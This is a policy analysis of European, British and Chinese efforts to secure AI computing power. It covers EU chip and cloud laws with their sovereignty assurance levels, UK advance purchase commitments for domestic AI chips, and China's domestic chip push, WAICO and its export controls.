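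The draft that Euronews described would give the Commission stronger powers in a crisis. It could organise joint purchases for several countries and ask factories that had received public subsidies to fill priority orders first. SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), from the chip industry's association, mentions further crisis measures for high-risk and highly critical sectors. Companies that shared supply data through a common platform would not have to answer the Commission's separate requests for information. Priority orders could help a carmaker that needs simple chips which European plants already produce, but they could not supply a data centre with leading-edge AI chips until a factory in Europe makes them.

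Funding is also uncertain. The Commission has in mind €120 billion of public and private investment, according to *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority* (van Gerven, 2026). But governments are still negotiating the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes* reports that the industry likes the plan but is waiting to see whether the funding matches it.

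### Data centres and AI gigafactories

The second law, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), covers data centres and cloud providers. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission wants to raise it to 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

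Summaries of the law disagree about when the EU is supposed to triple its data-centre capacity. In its memorandum, the Commission aims to triple capacity in the next five to seven years (2031 to 2033) and, as a separate goal, to reach the capacity Europe needs by 2035. The law's articles on data centres make neither goal binding. They require the Commission only to measure capacity, demand and the gap between them. The Commission estimates that the EU had 12.4 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts less than it needed. Tripling that capacity would bring it to about 37 gigawatts.

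To speed up building, each member state where companies are adding data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law entering into force. The government would carry out the common environmental and planning checks for the zone in advance and issue a single basic permit. Authorities would then have at most 12 months to decide on a complete application for a data centre there. The Commission could also designate some data centres as strategic projects, which would make it easier for them to get public support. To qualify, a project would have to meet two of five criteria, one of which is using chips or servers designed or made in the EU.

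A related programme supports AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres that can train advanced models. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 planned for up to five of them, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and a €20 billion fund to attract private investors. The call for projects followed in July 2026. The new cloud law would also require governments to include measures for investing in such infrastructure in their national AI strategies.

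Five gigafactories would have 500,000 chips in total. If each chip were only as powerful as an H100, that would be less than a fifth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China in April 2026. Newer chips would provide considerably more computing power. Five sites could therefore make Europe a serious place to train models, but probably not an equal of the United States.

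The law also sets out a way to share existing machines for training. Three or more member states could pool computing time for a project on advanced AI, and the EU would at least match their contribution from its own share of Europe's public supercomputers, as far as capacity allowed. This part of the law comes closest to solving the problem of June 2026, because it could produce a European model that Washington could not withdraw.

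If Europe builds data centres quickly, most of them will have to use American-designed chips made in Taiwan, because European plants will not make leading-edge AI chips before the 2030s. Europe would gain legal control over more machines but spend more on foreign chips. Supporters can answer that installed chips keep working even if the maker's government stops exports, which gives Europe a few years to respond, whereas a rented service can stop the same day.

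### The four Union assurance levels

The most contested part of the cloud law concerns what public bodies may buy. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four "Union assurance levels". To qualify for a level, a provider must also meet the conditions of all the levels below it.

| Level | Main demands | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? | Expected share of public uses |
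|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider has a legal base in the EU and keeps equipment and customer data there, unless the public body asks otherwise. It assesses itself. | Yes, unless its home country makes it report unexploited software flaws to the authorities | 70% |
| 2 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU. Foreign companies may not train AI on data from the service. An independent auditor checks. | Yes, if it can show that its owner or a foreign government cannot reach the data, disrupt the service or impose sanctions through it | 20% |
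| 3 | Staff are EU citizens, with security clearance where they handle classified information. | Only if the Commission has approved its home country | 9% |
| 4 | The service has the highest grade of cybersecurity certificate, and no foreign country or company controls the development of its software. | No | 1% |

The shares are the Commission's estimates. The top three levels total 30%. This fits the cost calculations Agence Europe reports, in which about 30% of a public body's systems move to a sovereign cloud.

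The level 1 condition on software flaws would probably exclude Chinese-owned providers, because China has required companies to report such flaws to the government since 2021. An American company with a European subsidiary could meet the condition, so most public uses would remain open to the companies that dominate the market today.

Each government would decide which level its activities need. Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, it would have to identify the public activities that matter for public order in fields such as health, energy, defence and justice. It would consider how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign state read them or interrupted the service. The activities it identified would need level 2, 3 or 4, and all others would need level 1. If the Commission thought a government had chosen the wrong level, it could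 set another. A public body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so.

A buyer could go outside the system if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. These exceptions protect public services from having to use a poor product, but a ministry that does not want to switch could rely on them for years.

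Moving would cost a large body such as a ministry €16.6 million to €18.6 million over five years, or around €3.5 million a year, according to Agence Europe. A medium-sized town would pay around €1 million a year. One can treat this as an insurance premium. If a sudden cut-off would do €100 million of damage to a ministry, paying €3.5 million a year is worthwhile when the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 3.5%, leaving aside any other benefits. Nobody knows how likely a cut-off is. The higher levels are easiest to justify for services such as emergency dispatch or border control, where even a short interruption would do great harm.

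The levels also have two large gaps. The annex excludes hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia chips. The law's definition of a cloud service covers how a provider delivers an AI model but not the model itself. A German ministry running an American model on a level 4 cloud could still lose access to future versions if the US government restricted them. The framework protects data and the continuity of computing services much better than it protects access to chips or models.

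For level 3, the Commission could approve a foreign country only if it met six conditions. The EU must already have recognised the country's data protection as adequate, and the country must have no power over its providers that conflicts with EU rules on access to non-personal data. It must be unable to make providers interrupt their services or enforce sanctions that European law does not accept. It must not prevent them from supplying the latest technology, and it must open its cloud market and its public contracts to European companies. The order of June 2026 stopped a company from supplying its latest technology, so the United States would find it hard to qualify.

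### Whether the rules discriminate

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records support from several EU groups. Other groups, mostly from outside the EU, fear losing market access and call the proposal discriminatory. At level 4, a company with excellent security and European staff and data centres could still fail because of who owns it. Critics would rather judge providers by what they can show about their service. A member survey by DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, lists as possible changes a test based on control instead of EU ownership and a way for providers from trusted allies to qualify.

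The Commission replies that ownership matters because it determines whose orders a company must obey. American providers have launched special versions of their services for European customers concerned about sovereignty, but the Commission thinks these do not solve the problem, because the parent company is still subject to foreign law and could be forced to hand over data or reduce the service. Encryption and other technical measures can keep data secret, but they cannot make a parent company continue a service that its government has ordered it to stop. In June, Anthropic withdrew its models from allied users who had done nothing wrong, which supports the Commission's argument.

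The legal defence relies on exceptions in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement. The agreement normally requires members to treat one another's companies equally, but it allows exceptions necessary to protect public order or safety. The European Commission argues that critical dependence, espionage and sabotage threaten public order. Only a small share of uses fall under levels 3 and 4, which helps this defence because it suggests that the Commission has limited the strictest rules to the cases that need them.

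The Commission's industrial aims weaken its public-order argument. The procurement agreement does not excuse disguised restrictions on trade, and the proposal is also meant to help European providers grow. In tenders for innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would have to award some points for a bidder's contribution to the European industry. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120, or 12.5%. The criterion must not decide the contract, but in practice it could when two bids are close. The public-order argument is convincing for a defence ministry's data, but it would be hard to use it to justify preferring European hardware in an ordinary office system.

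The Commission also expects regulated private companies to copy the public sector's requirements. In special circumstances, it could require private operators in highly critical sectors, such as energy or banking, to assess their dependence and reduce the risks. Foreign providers could therefore lose more business than the 10% of public uses at the top two levels.

### The negotiations in December 2026

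Both laws were still proposals in early December 2026. Neither can take effect until Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on its text. In November, members of Parliament called for the cloud law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), a law-firm analysis, expects the sovereignty levels to be one of the main disputes between Parliament and the Council. On the chips law, the Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, had provisionally planned to adopt its opinion on December 2 or 3, according to EPP-CoR's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

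Even a quick agreement would take years to change what public bodies use. If the cloud law entered into force at the end of 2027, for example, governments would have until the end of 2028 to assess their risks. Bodies that had to change provider could then take until the end of 2029, around the time the planned European AI chip factory might begin pilot production.

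## The case for guaranteed government purchases of new chips

A start-up with a new chip needs customers before anyone knows how well the chip works. The European Commission wants to encourage early orders, and the British government has gone further by promising to spend £150 million on AI chips that do not yet exist. Economists call such a promise an advance market commitment, under which the buyer pays only if the product meets a stated standard. If the project fails, the company bears the loss, whereas the government would bear it if it had funded the research through a grant. Companies usually know more than officials do about their own chances of success.

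### Vaccines for countries that could not pay

The economist Michael Kremer and several colleagues developed the idea of guaranteed purchases in the early 2000s for vaccines against diseases that mostly affect poor countries. Drug companies had little reason to work on these vaccines because the patients had little money. Aid agencies could pay instead, but once a company has spent money on research and a factory, it cannot get that money back, so it will accept any price above the cost of making another dose. An agency that negotiates at that point can pay far less than the vaccine cost to develop, and a company that foresees this won't start developing the vaccine. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A binding promise to buy the vaccine solves it if companies trust the buyer and the price covers research as well as production.

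Kremer, Levin and Snyder explain in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the right purchase commitment depends on how close the product is to completion. If nobody knows how to make it, the buyer has to offer enough to pay for years of risky research. Once companies know how, the buyer mainly needs them to build enough capacity.

The largest test involved a nearly finished product. In 2007 the Gates Foundation and five governments, including Britain's, pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Under the scheme, which opened in 2009, companies agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund added $3.50 on the early doses. The donors wanted 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million a year, or 15% of the target, could collect $225 million, or 15% of the fund. This covered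 the extra $3.50 on the first 64 million of its 300 million doses.

Kremer and colleagues report that three vaccines qualified and that more than 150 million children received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have received a vaccine without the scheme, so to judge its effect, the economists compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. In poor countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years faster.

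The comparison suggests that the money sped up supply, although the two vaccines differed in other ways too. It is much weaker evidence that a promise to buy can lead to a new product. Pfizer and GSK had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the scheme opened. Médecins Sans Frontières criticised the donors for paying so much to two large companies. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified about ten years later.

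### Why chips are different

A government that guarantees to buy new chips cannot keep the same performance standard for a decade, as it could for a vaccine. Suppose that the best chips on the market improve by 40% a year and that a new chip takes 18 months to deliver. By delivery, the best rival chips would be about 66% better than today's best. A chip only 50% better than today's best would still pass a test fixed today, and the government would have to buy it even though better chips were already on sale.

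The government could instead compare the new chip with whatever is on sale at delivery. That protects the taxpayer, but the company's success then depends partly on what Nvidia releases before then. This lowers the company's chance of passing and makes the promise less valuable. The government has to choose who carries this risk. A reasonable compromise is to fix the test in advance but lower the price if competing chips have become better or cheaper by delivery.

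"Better" is also hard to define. In September 2026 British researchers released a test of AI chips that measures cost, speed and accuracy on realistic tasks, including tasks where a model uses other software. They found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest, according to EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), an announcement from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. A buyer who tests only speed may choose chips that are too expensive to run.

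Chips also have plenty of rich customers, so Kremer's original argument about poor patients does not apply. A company with a clearly superior AI chip could sell it to any large cloud provider. The case for guaranteed chip purchases relies on a smaller problem, which is that each customer would prefer to wait for another to go first. The first customer for an unproven chip has to adapt its software, put up with faults and accept that the supplier may go bankrupt, while later customers learn from its experience for free. A government that buys first pays for information that the whole market can use.

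### How large the promise has to be

Consider a firm that must spend £60 million to develop a chip. The state promises to buy £150 million worth if the chip passes a test. Producing those chips costs half of that, or £75 million, and the firm has no other customers. It will invest if

p(R − C) > D

where p is its chance of passing, R the promised purchases, C the production cost and D the development cost. The firm pays for development whether or not it passes, but pays for production only if it does.

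| Chance of passing | Share of the order | Expected margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | all | £52.5 million | stays out |
| 85% | all | £63.75 million | invests |
| 85% | half | £31.9 million | stays out |
| 100% | half | £37.5 million | stays out |

The firm needs an 80% chance of passing to break even, which is high for a new type of chip. If the state splits the order between two winners, neither firm invests, even if both are certain to pass, so an arrangement that in principle provides two suppliers could leave the government with none.

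Sales to other customers change this result. With a 70% chance of passing, a firm with the whole order would invest if passing also led to about £11 million in profit from other buyers. A firm with half the order would need about £48 million. Whether a modest public order is enough can therefore depend on how much profit the company expects from private customers.

A grant would also help. If the state paid £10 million of the development cost, the firm would invest at a 70% chance of passing, even with no other sales. But the state would lose the £10 million if the chip failed. Governments often combine the two methods for this reason, as Britain does.

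### What Britain has promised

In a ministerial letter of November 2025, the UK Government (2025) committed up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, to buy AI chips for public supercomputers once the chips reached a high standard of performance. Ministers modelled the promise on the government's purchases of COVID vaccines, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The comparison is loose, because governments often paid for part of those vaccines in advance and accepted that they might lose the money. That made the vaccine deals much safer for companies than a promise to pay only on success.

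On June 8, 2026, the UK government raised its commitment to buy inference chips to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). A further £250 million purchase of specialised hardware will follow. Both are part of a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers, small companies and public bodies free computing power. The machine will combine several kinds of chip, each suited to different work.

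DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the technology department's call for organisations willing to host the machine, schedules the first phase to start running in early 2028. The new inference chips and some additional capacity will need up to 10 megawatts of power in that phase. The second phase, due in the 2029–30 financial year, will bring the total to between 20 and 30 megawatts. The remaining £350 million is for hardware from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure, so less than half of the budget is available for proven technology.

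This machine is large for researchers but small by the AI industry's standards. Thirty megawatts could power at most 30,000 chips of 1,000 watts each, and fewer in practice because cooling and other equipment also use power. Each of the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips.

The rest of the £1.1 billion plan supports companies before and after the purchase. It includes £120 million for developing and testing new hardware, of which at least £20 million will expand a laboratory where companies can try their chips on real tasks. The state-owned British Business Bank will put up to £150 million into a fund for hardware companies, and another £80 million will pay for training. Judging by the worked example, the development money may matter as much as the purchase, because it lowers the cost a company has to recover.

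Ministers have given two main reasons for acting as an early customer. The first is dependence on foreign suppliers. City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race* reported that Kendall, then the technology secretary, pointed to the dominance of five companies in AI computing power. The second is that foreign companies keep buying British chip companies. SoftBank of Japan bought the AI chip designer Graphcore in 2024, and the American company Qualcomm bought Alphawave for $2.4 billion a year later. The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* argues that Britain has the engineers and the research but has lacked customers at home and patient investors.

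Government purchases would not prevent the next sale of a chip company to a foreign buyer. A company with a government contract and a proven chip is a more attractive target than one without them. The contract might still let the founders refuse an early offer, and the state could attach conditions to its orders or block a takeover on security grounds.

The plan also does not reserve the purchases for British companies. According to Raconteur's *UK AI funding*, ministers say only that they want British designs in the machine and that British firms are well placed to compete. An open contest gives researchers the best chips and makes a legal challenge from foreign suppliers less likely. But if an American start-up wins, the British public will have paid to develop another American chip.

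Even a successful British chip company would give Britain only part of the supply chain, and the government says it will not try to copy every stage. A chip designed in Bristol and made by TSMC would still need production capacity in Taiwan, so Britain would be exposed to many of the same disruptions as with an Nvidia chip. The gain would be British ownership of the design and more bargaining power.

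### The award due in summer 2026

The government planned to award the £150 million contract in the summer of 2026. When DSIT updated its call for a host site on July 29, it still said the award would come "this summer". By early December the government had apparently not announced a winner. It did not mention a chip order when its investment fund backed the British designers OLIX in July and Fractile in November, although both make inference chips and are obvious candidates. The department may be running late, or may have signed a contract without publicising it.

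On December 2 the government did announce contracts under a different programme, in which the state also acts as an early customer. The defence company Arondite will receive £3.1 million to help the armed forces run AI on the front line, and Doubleword £2 million to make running AI models cheaper, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. Neither contract is for chips. The programme pays small companies to develop technology for particular public needs and lets them keep the intellectual property, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

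The test for the chips is almost as unclear as the award. The UK Government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* defines an advance market commitment as a binding promise based on technical specifications agreed beforehand. The only specification it gives is that the hardware must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware". It does not say whether a chip must do more work per second, per pound or per watt, or on which models. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to 2026, when the government was due to choose, or to 2028, when the chips should start work. A company needs to know these things to estimate its chance of passing, and the worked example shows how much depends on that estimate. DSIT may have given bidders a more exact test in private.

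The British scheme also differs from the vaccine scheme in how it chooses suppliers. Any company whose vaccine met the standard could join and claim a share of the fund. The British government intends to pick suppliers about 18 months before their chips go into service. Early selection gives the winners more certainty and helps them raise money. But officials must judge which unfinished chip will succeed, a decision that an advance commitment is meant to leave to the companies. A better design that appears in 2027 would have to wait for the £250 million purchase.

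### Whether £150 million can make a difference

Critics can fairly say the sums are tiny. When the promise was still £100 million, Kendall conceded that it "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending. Dina (2026), in *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW*, reported that two foreign companies pledged far more for AI in Britain the same week the government published its plan: £2 billion from AMD and £1.7 billion from Nebius. The government hopes Britain can win 5% of a world AI chip market that it expects to reach $1 trillion a year in the early 2030s. That share would bring in $50 billion a year, and the government's commitment of about $200 million is 0.4% of that amount.

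Supporters reply that the order is meant to attract private money, not replace it. A working installation in a national supercomputer would show other buyers that the chip is reliable, and a signed contract gives investors some revenue to count on. An executive at Oriole Networks, a British company that uses light to connect chips, told Raconteur that the key change was the government becoming a customer as well as an investor. Oriole stands to benefit from the plan, so this is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound for a small company with no large customers.

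The net cost to the state is also less than £150 million, because it gets usable chips. If the same computing power from Nvidia would have cost £120 million, for example, the subsidy is £30 million. This is the best argument for a purchase over a grant of the same size. The argument holds only if the chips pass a demanding test and researchers can use them without rewriting much of their software.

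Two British companies raised a great deal of money after the government first made its promise:

| Company | Date | Amount raised | State investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIX | early 2026 | $220 million | none announced |
| Fractile | May 2026 | $220 million | none announced |
| OLIX | July 2026 | $312 million | Sovereign AI |
| Fractile | November 2026 | about $720 million | Sovereign AI, British Business Bank |

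The total is almost $1.5 billion, about seven times the commitment. UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026) values OLIX at $3.3 billion after its July round. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) values Fractile at more than £5 billion. EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026) attributes the $720 million figure to Fractile's founder.

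Investors were already rushing into the field before the government made its promise, so it is hard to credit the promise with these investments. European start-ups in AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €1.6 billion in 2024 and €4.3 billion in 2025, according to Sifted's *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure*. The government made its promise in late November 2025, too late to explain much of that growth. The American investors Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund led Fractile's May round, according to City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*. That round came before the government raised the promised sum to £150 million.

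Fractile also had other attractions. The Next Web reported that it was in talks with Anthropic, which could become a far larger customer than a public supercomputer. The state also invested in the later rounds through its Sovereign AI fund, so the effect of a possible chip order is hard to separate from the effect of public investment. The fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million, a small part of a round this size, but its support may have reassured other investors. The government also tends to back companies that private investors already like. Comparing companies that narrowly won an order with similar ones that narrowly lost would give better evidence, but the government would have to publish who applied.

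These rounds also weaken the case for giving Fractile or OLIX the order. A company that has just raised over £500 million will build its chip whether or not the state promises it a margin of £75 million. A smaller company with a £50 million development programme might go ahead only if it had that promise. The government could get more new chips for its money by choosing suppliers that need the order, although such companies are more likely to fail.

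### The EU's promise to buy American chips

The European Union plans to spend about 200 times the British commitment, but on suppliers that need no help. In a joint statement on trade with the United States on August 21, 2025, the EU said it "intends to purchase at least $40 billion worth of U.S. AI chips" for its computing centres. It also said it planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place.

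The word "intends" in the statement creates no legal duty to buy the chips. The statement names no buyer and sets no deadline, and the European Commission cannot order private cloud companies to buy them. The statement also gives no rule for counting purchases, so an American company's order for its data centre in Ireland might qualify. European data centres would have bought many of these chips anyway, since they had few alternatives. The promise therefore did little to create demand. Its main value was diplomatic, as part of a deal in which the United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%.

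The EU's clearest step since then towards buying on this scale is the July 2026 call for AI gigafactories. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the 500,000 chips for five gigafactories would cost $20 billion, half of the stated sum. Private companies would have to account for most of the rest.

An established supplier such as Nvidia does not need an advance commitment, because it has already developed its chips, tested them with thousands of customers and found more buyers than it can easily serve. A European promise to buy more of its chips may help Europe secure its share, but it gives no new company a reason to enter the market. The promise is also in tension with the Commission's later efforts, in Chips Act 2.0, to find customers for European chips. The two policies can coexist until European factories make leading-edge AI chips. After that, each large order for American chips could take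 away one of the early customers a European producer needs.

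## The case for Chinese self-reliance and the organisation China founded

The Chinese government believes that relying on foreign chips is dangerous at any price, because another government can stop the supply. US-led restrictions already keep the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Officials therefore want China to make its own hardware, even if that hardware is worse for some years. Abroad, they argue that a few countries and companies should not keep AI for themselves.

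When Washington announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, China's commerce ministry objected that it would harm companies everywhere, including American ones, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that Beijing sees such controls as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping, who wants AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance.

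The American order of June 2026, which cut off allied users from two Anthropic models, made this argument more persuasive. Washington later lifted the restrictions, but a customer can't plan around rules that change within months. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, thinks such reversals could make China look like the more predictable partner.

### Domestic chips and guaranteed customers

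The Chinese government pays for part of the domestic programme through a national chip investment fund. The fund's third phase, launched in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two phases combined.

Chinese chip designers also needed customers, because most buyers preferred Nvidia's chips and the software written for them. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The Financial Times reported that month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work. Reuters reported in December that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

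These rules give suppliers much more certainty than Britain's promise to buy chips that pass a test. But state-funded data centres have to use Chinese chips even if the chips are poor, so the pressure to improve must come from competition among Chinese designers.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. A large model's calculations run on many chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting, and adding more achieves little. Huawei's experience in telecommunications helps here. Its CloudMatrix 384, released in 2025, uses fast optical links to make 384 Ascend 910C chips work almost as one machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with an Nvidia system from the same period:

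| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second, each chip | about 780 | 2,500 |
| Quadrillion operations per second, whole system | 300 | 180 |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |

Huawei's system has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's, although each of its chips is less than a third as fast. Even if the Huawei chips spent 30% of their time waiting and the Nvidia chips none, Huawei's system would still deliver about 17% more computing power. However, it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for each operation. China can tolerate this better than most countries because it has been adding power stations quickly.

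In September 2025, Huawei announced a much larger system for the end of 2026, with 8,192 Ascend 950 chips. Each chip would perform about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the whole system would equal roughly 4,000 H100s.

### What China still cannot make

Linking chips helps only if factories can produce enough of them. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the previous year's number. Each is worth about three-quarters of an H100, so that would be some 450,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. Actual output may have been quite different.

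SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines, so it makes advanced chips with older lithography machines, many of them from ASML. It has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei also got some of its supply from outside China. The American think tank CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies for front companies that passed them on to Huawei.

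China has been trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in Shenzhen could generate the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

Memory is another weak point. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies had to rely on stockpiles while they learned to make it. Huawei has announced its own memory for the Ascend 950, with up to 144 gigabytes per chip, half as much as Nvidia's B300 has.

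The programme had not closed the gap with the United States by mid-2026, when the American share of newly supplied compute was still rising. But self-reliance can be worthwhile without parity, because even mediocre domestic chips would let hospitals, factories and armed forces keep using AI during a complete cut-off. Such chips help less with training the best models, where having several times less computing power is a serious handicap.

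### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's case to other countries relies on access to AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the plan as a response to developing countries that wanted help closing the gap in AI.

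On July 16, 2026, 29 states signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Kazakhstan also signed, a month after joining Pax Silica. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as arguing that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

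Dominica signed on July 30, and seven more states followed the next day: Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. That brought the total to 37. On November 9, according to the financial news outlet Yicai, a foreign ministry spokesperson said there were 38 founding members but did not name the newest one.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 of the 37 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the world's population is lower, at around 40% (about 3.3 billion people), and China accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

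Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO has a Secretariat and a Council of all the members, which makes the decisions. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted.

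The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved ratification on November 6, and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so, which left WAICO needing at least two more. Magliveras worries that it could start with only three members and that one vote might then carry a decision. This could happen only if two members were present and one abstained, because a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. Even so, an organisation of three would have little claim to represent the world.

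### Whether WAICO members must provide computing power

Nothing in the purposes and functions that Magliveras sets out obliges a member to supply chips, computing time or AI models. The aims include making AI technologies and services more accessible, and the Organization's functions are forms of cooperation:

- matching countries that need AI with others that can supply it
- helping members build skills and institutions
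- aligning their AI strategies, rules and technical standards
- encouraging joint research and open-source software
- supporting the work of the UN and other international organisations

The matching service might lead a Chinese cloud company to offer Kenya computing time, for example, but the company could refuse or set any price. Members' clearest binding duty is to pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, with adjustments possible for poorer countries. A state that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

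Some members evidently hoped for more. At the conference that followed the signing, Cambodia's prime minister called for developing countries to get wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global (2026). Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years (1,000 a year for the whole developing world), centres for AI applications run with regional organisations, and an AI system for weather warnings in 30 countries. China alone made these promises, and they include no specific amount of computing power.

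Blablová thinks WAICO mostly brings projects that China already runs with individual countries under one organisation. In the same CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 expects it to have a larger effect. He argues that training officials and setting standards gradually shape what governments regard as normal, and that China would use this influence to spread state control of information. Members could answer that they now have a vote on standards that others would otherwise write without them. Which of these views is right will depend on what the Secretariat does once it has staff and a budget.

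### Control over refined minerals

China has much more leverage over minerals than over chips because it dominates refining. On October 9, 2025, it announced controls that went much further than its 2023 restrictions on gallium and germanium. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* (Cui, 2025) recounts that, ten days earlier, the US Commerce Department had extended its trade blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China's response included controls on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or methods, similar to American rules that reach foreign-made products. A product could need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up just 0.1% of its value, or $10 of a $10,000 component. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), officials would also look more closely at sales for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses.

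A month later, China suspended these rules for a year as part of a trade truce. Chinese officials present such controls as a matter of national security, but the timing suggests they are also useful for bargaining. A foreign chipmaker cannot quickly replace a refined metal, so the threat of restricting supply may be enough to win concessions.

Beijing also restricts the knowledge needed to build refineries elsewhere. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that exporters need permission to send gallium extraction methods abroad. This slows competitors but cannot stop them indefinitely. Each new restriction also gives foreign buyers another reason to pay for a second source.

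### The draft controls of October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. In recent years it has mostly added technologies for rare earths, magnets and batteries, where other countries depend on China, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. They would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

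The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for defence, government or critical infrastructure. The licensed group includes designs for AI chips with stacked or closely packaged parts, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. These designs may be especially valuable to China because they can raise a chip's performance without EUV machines.

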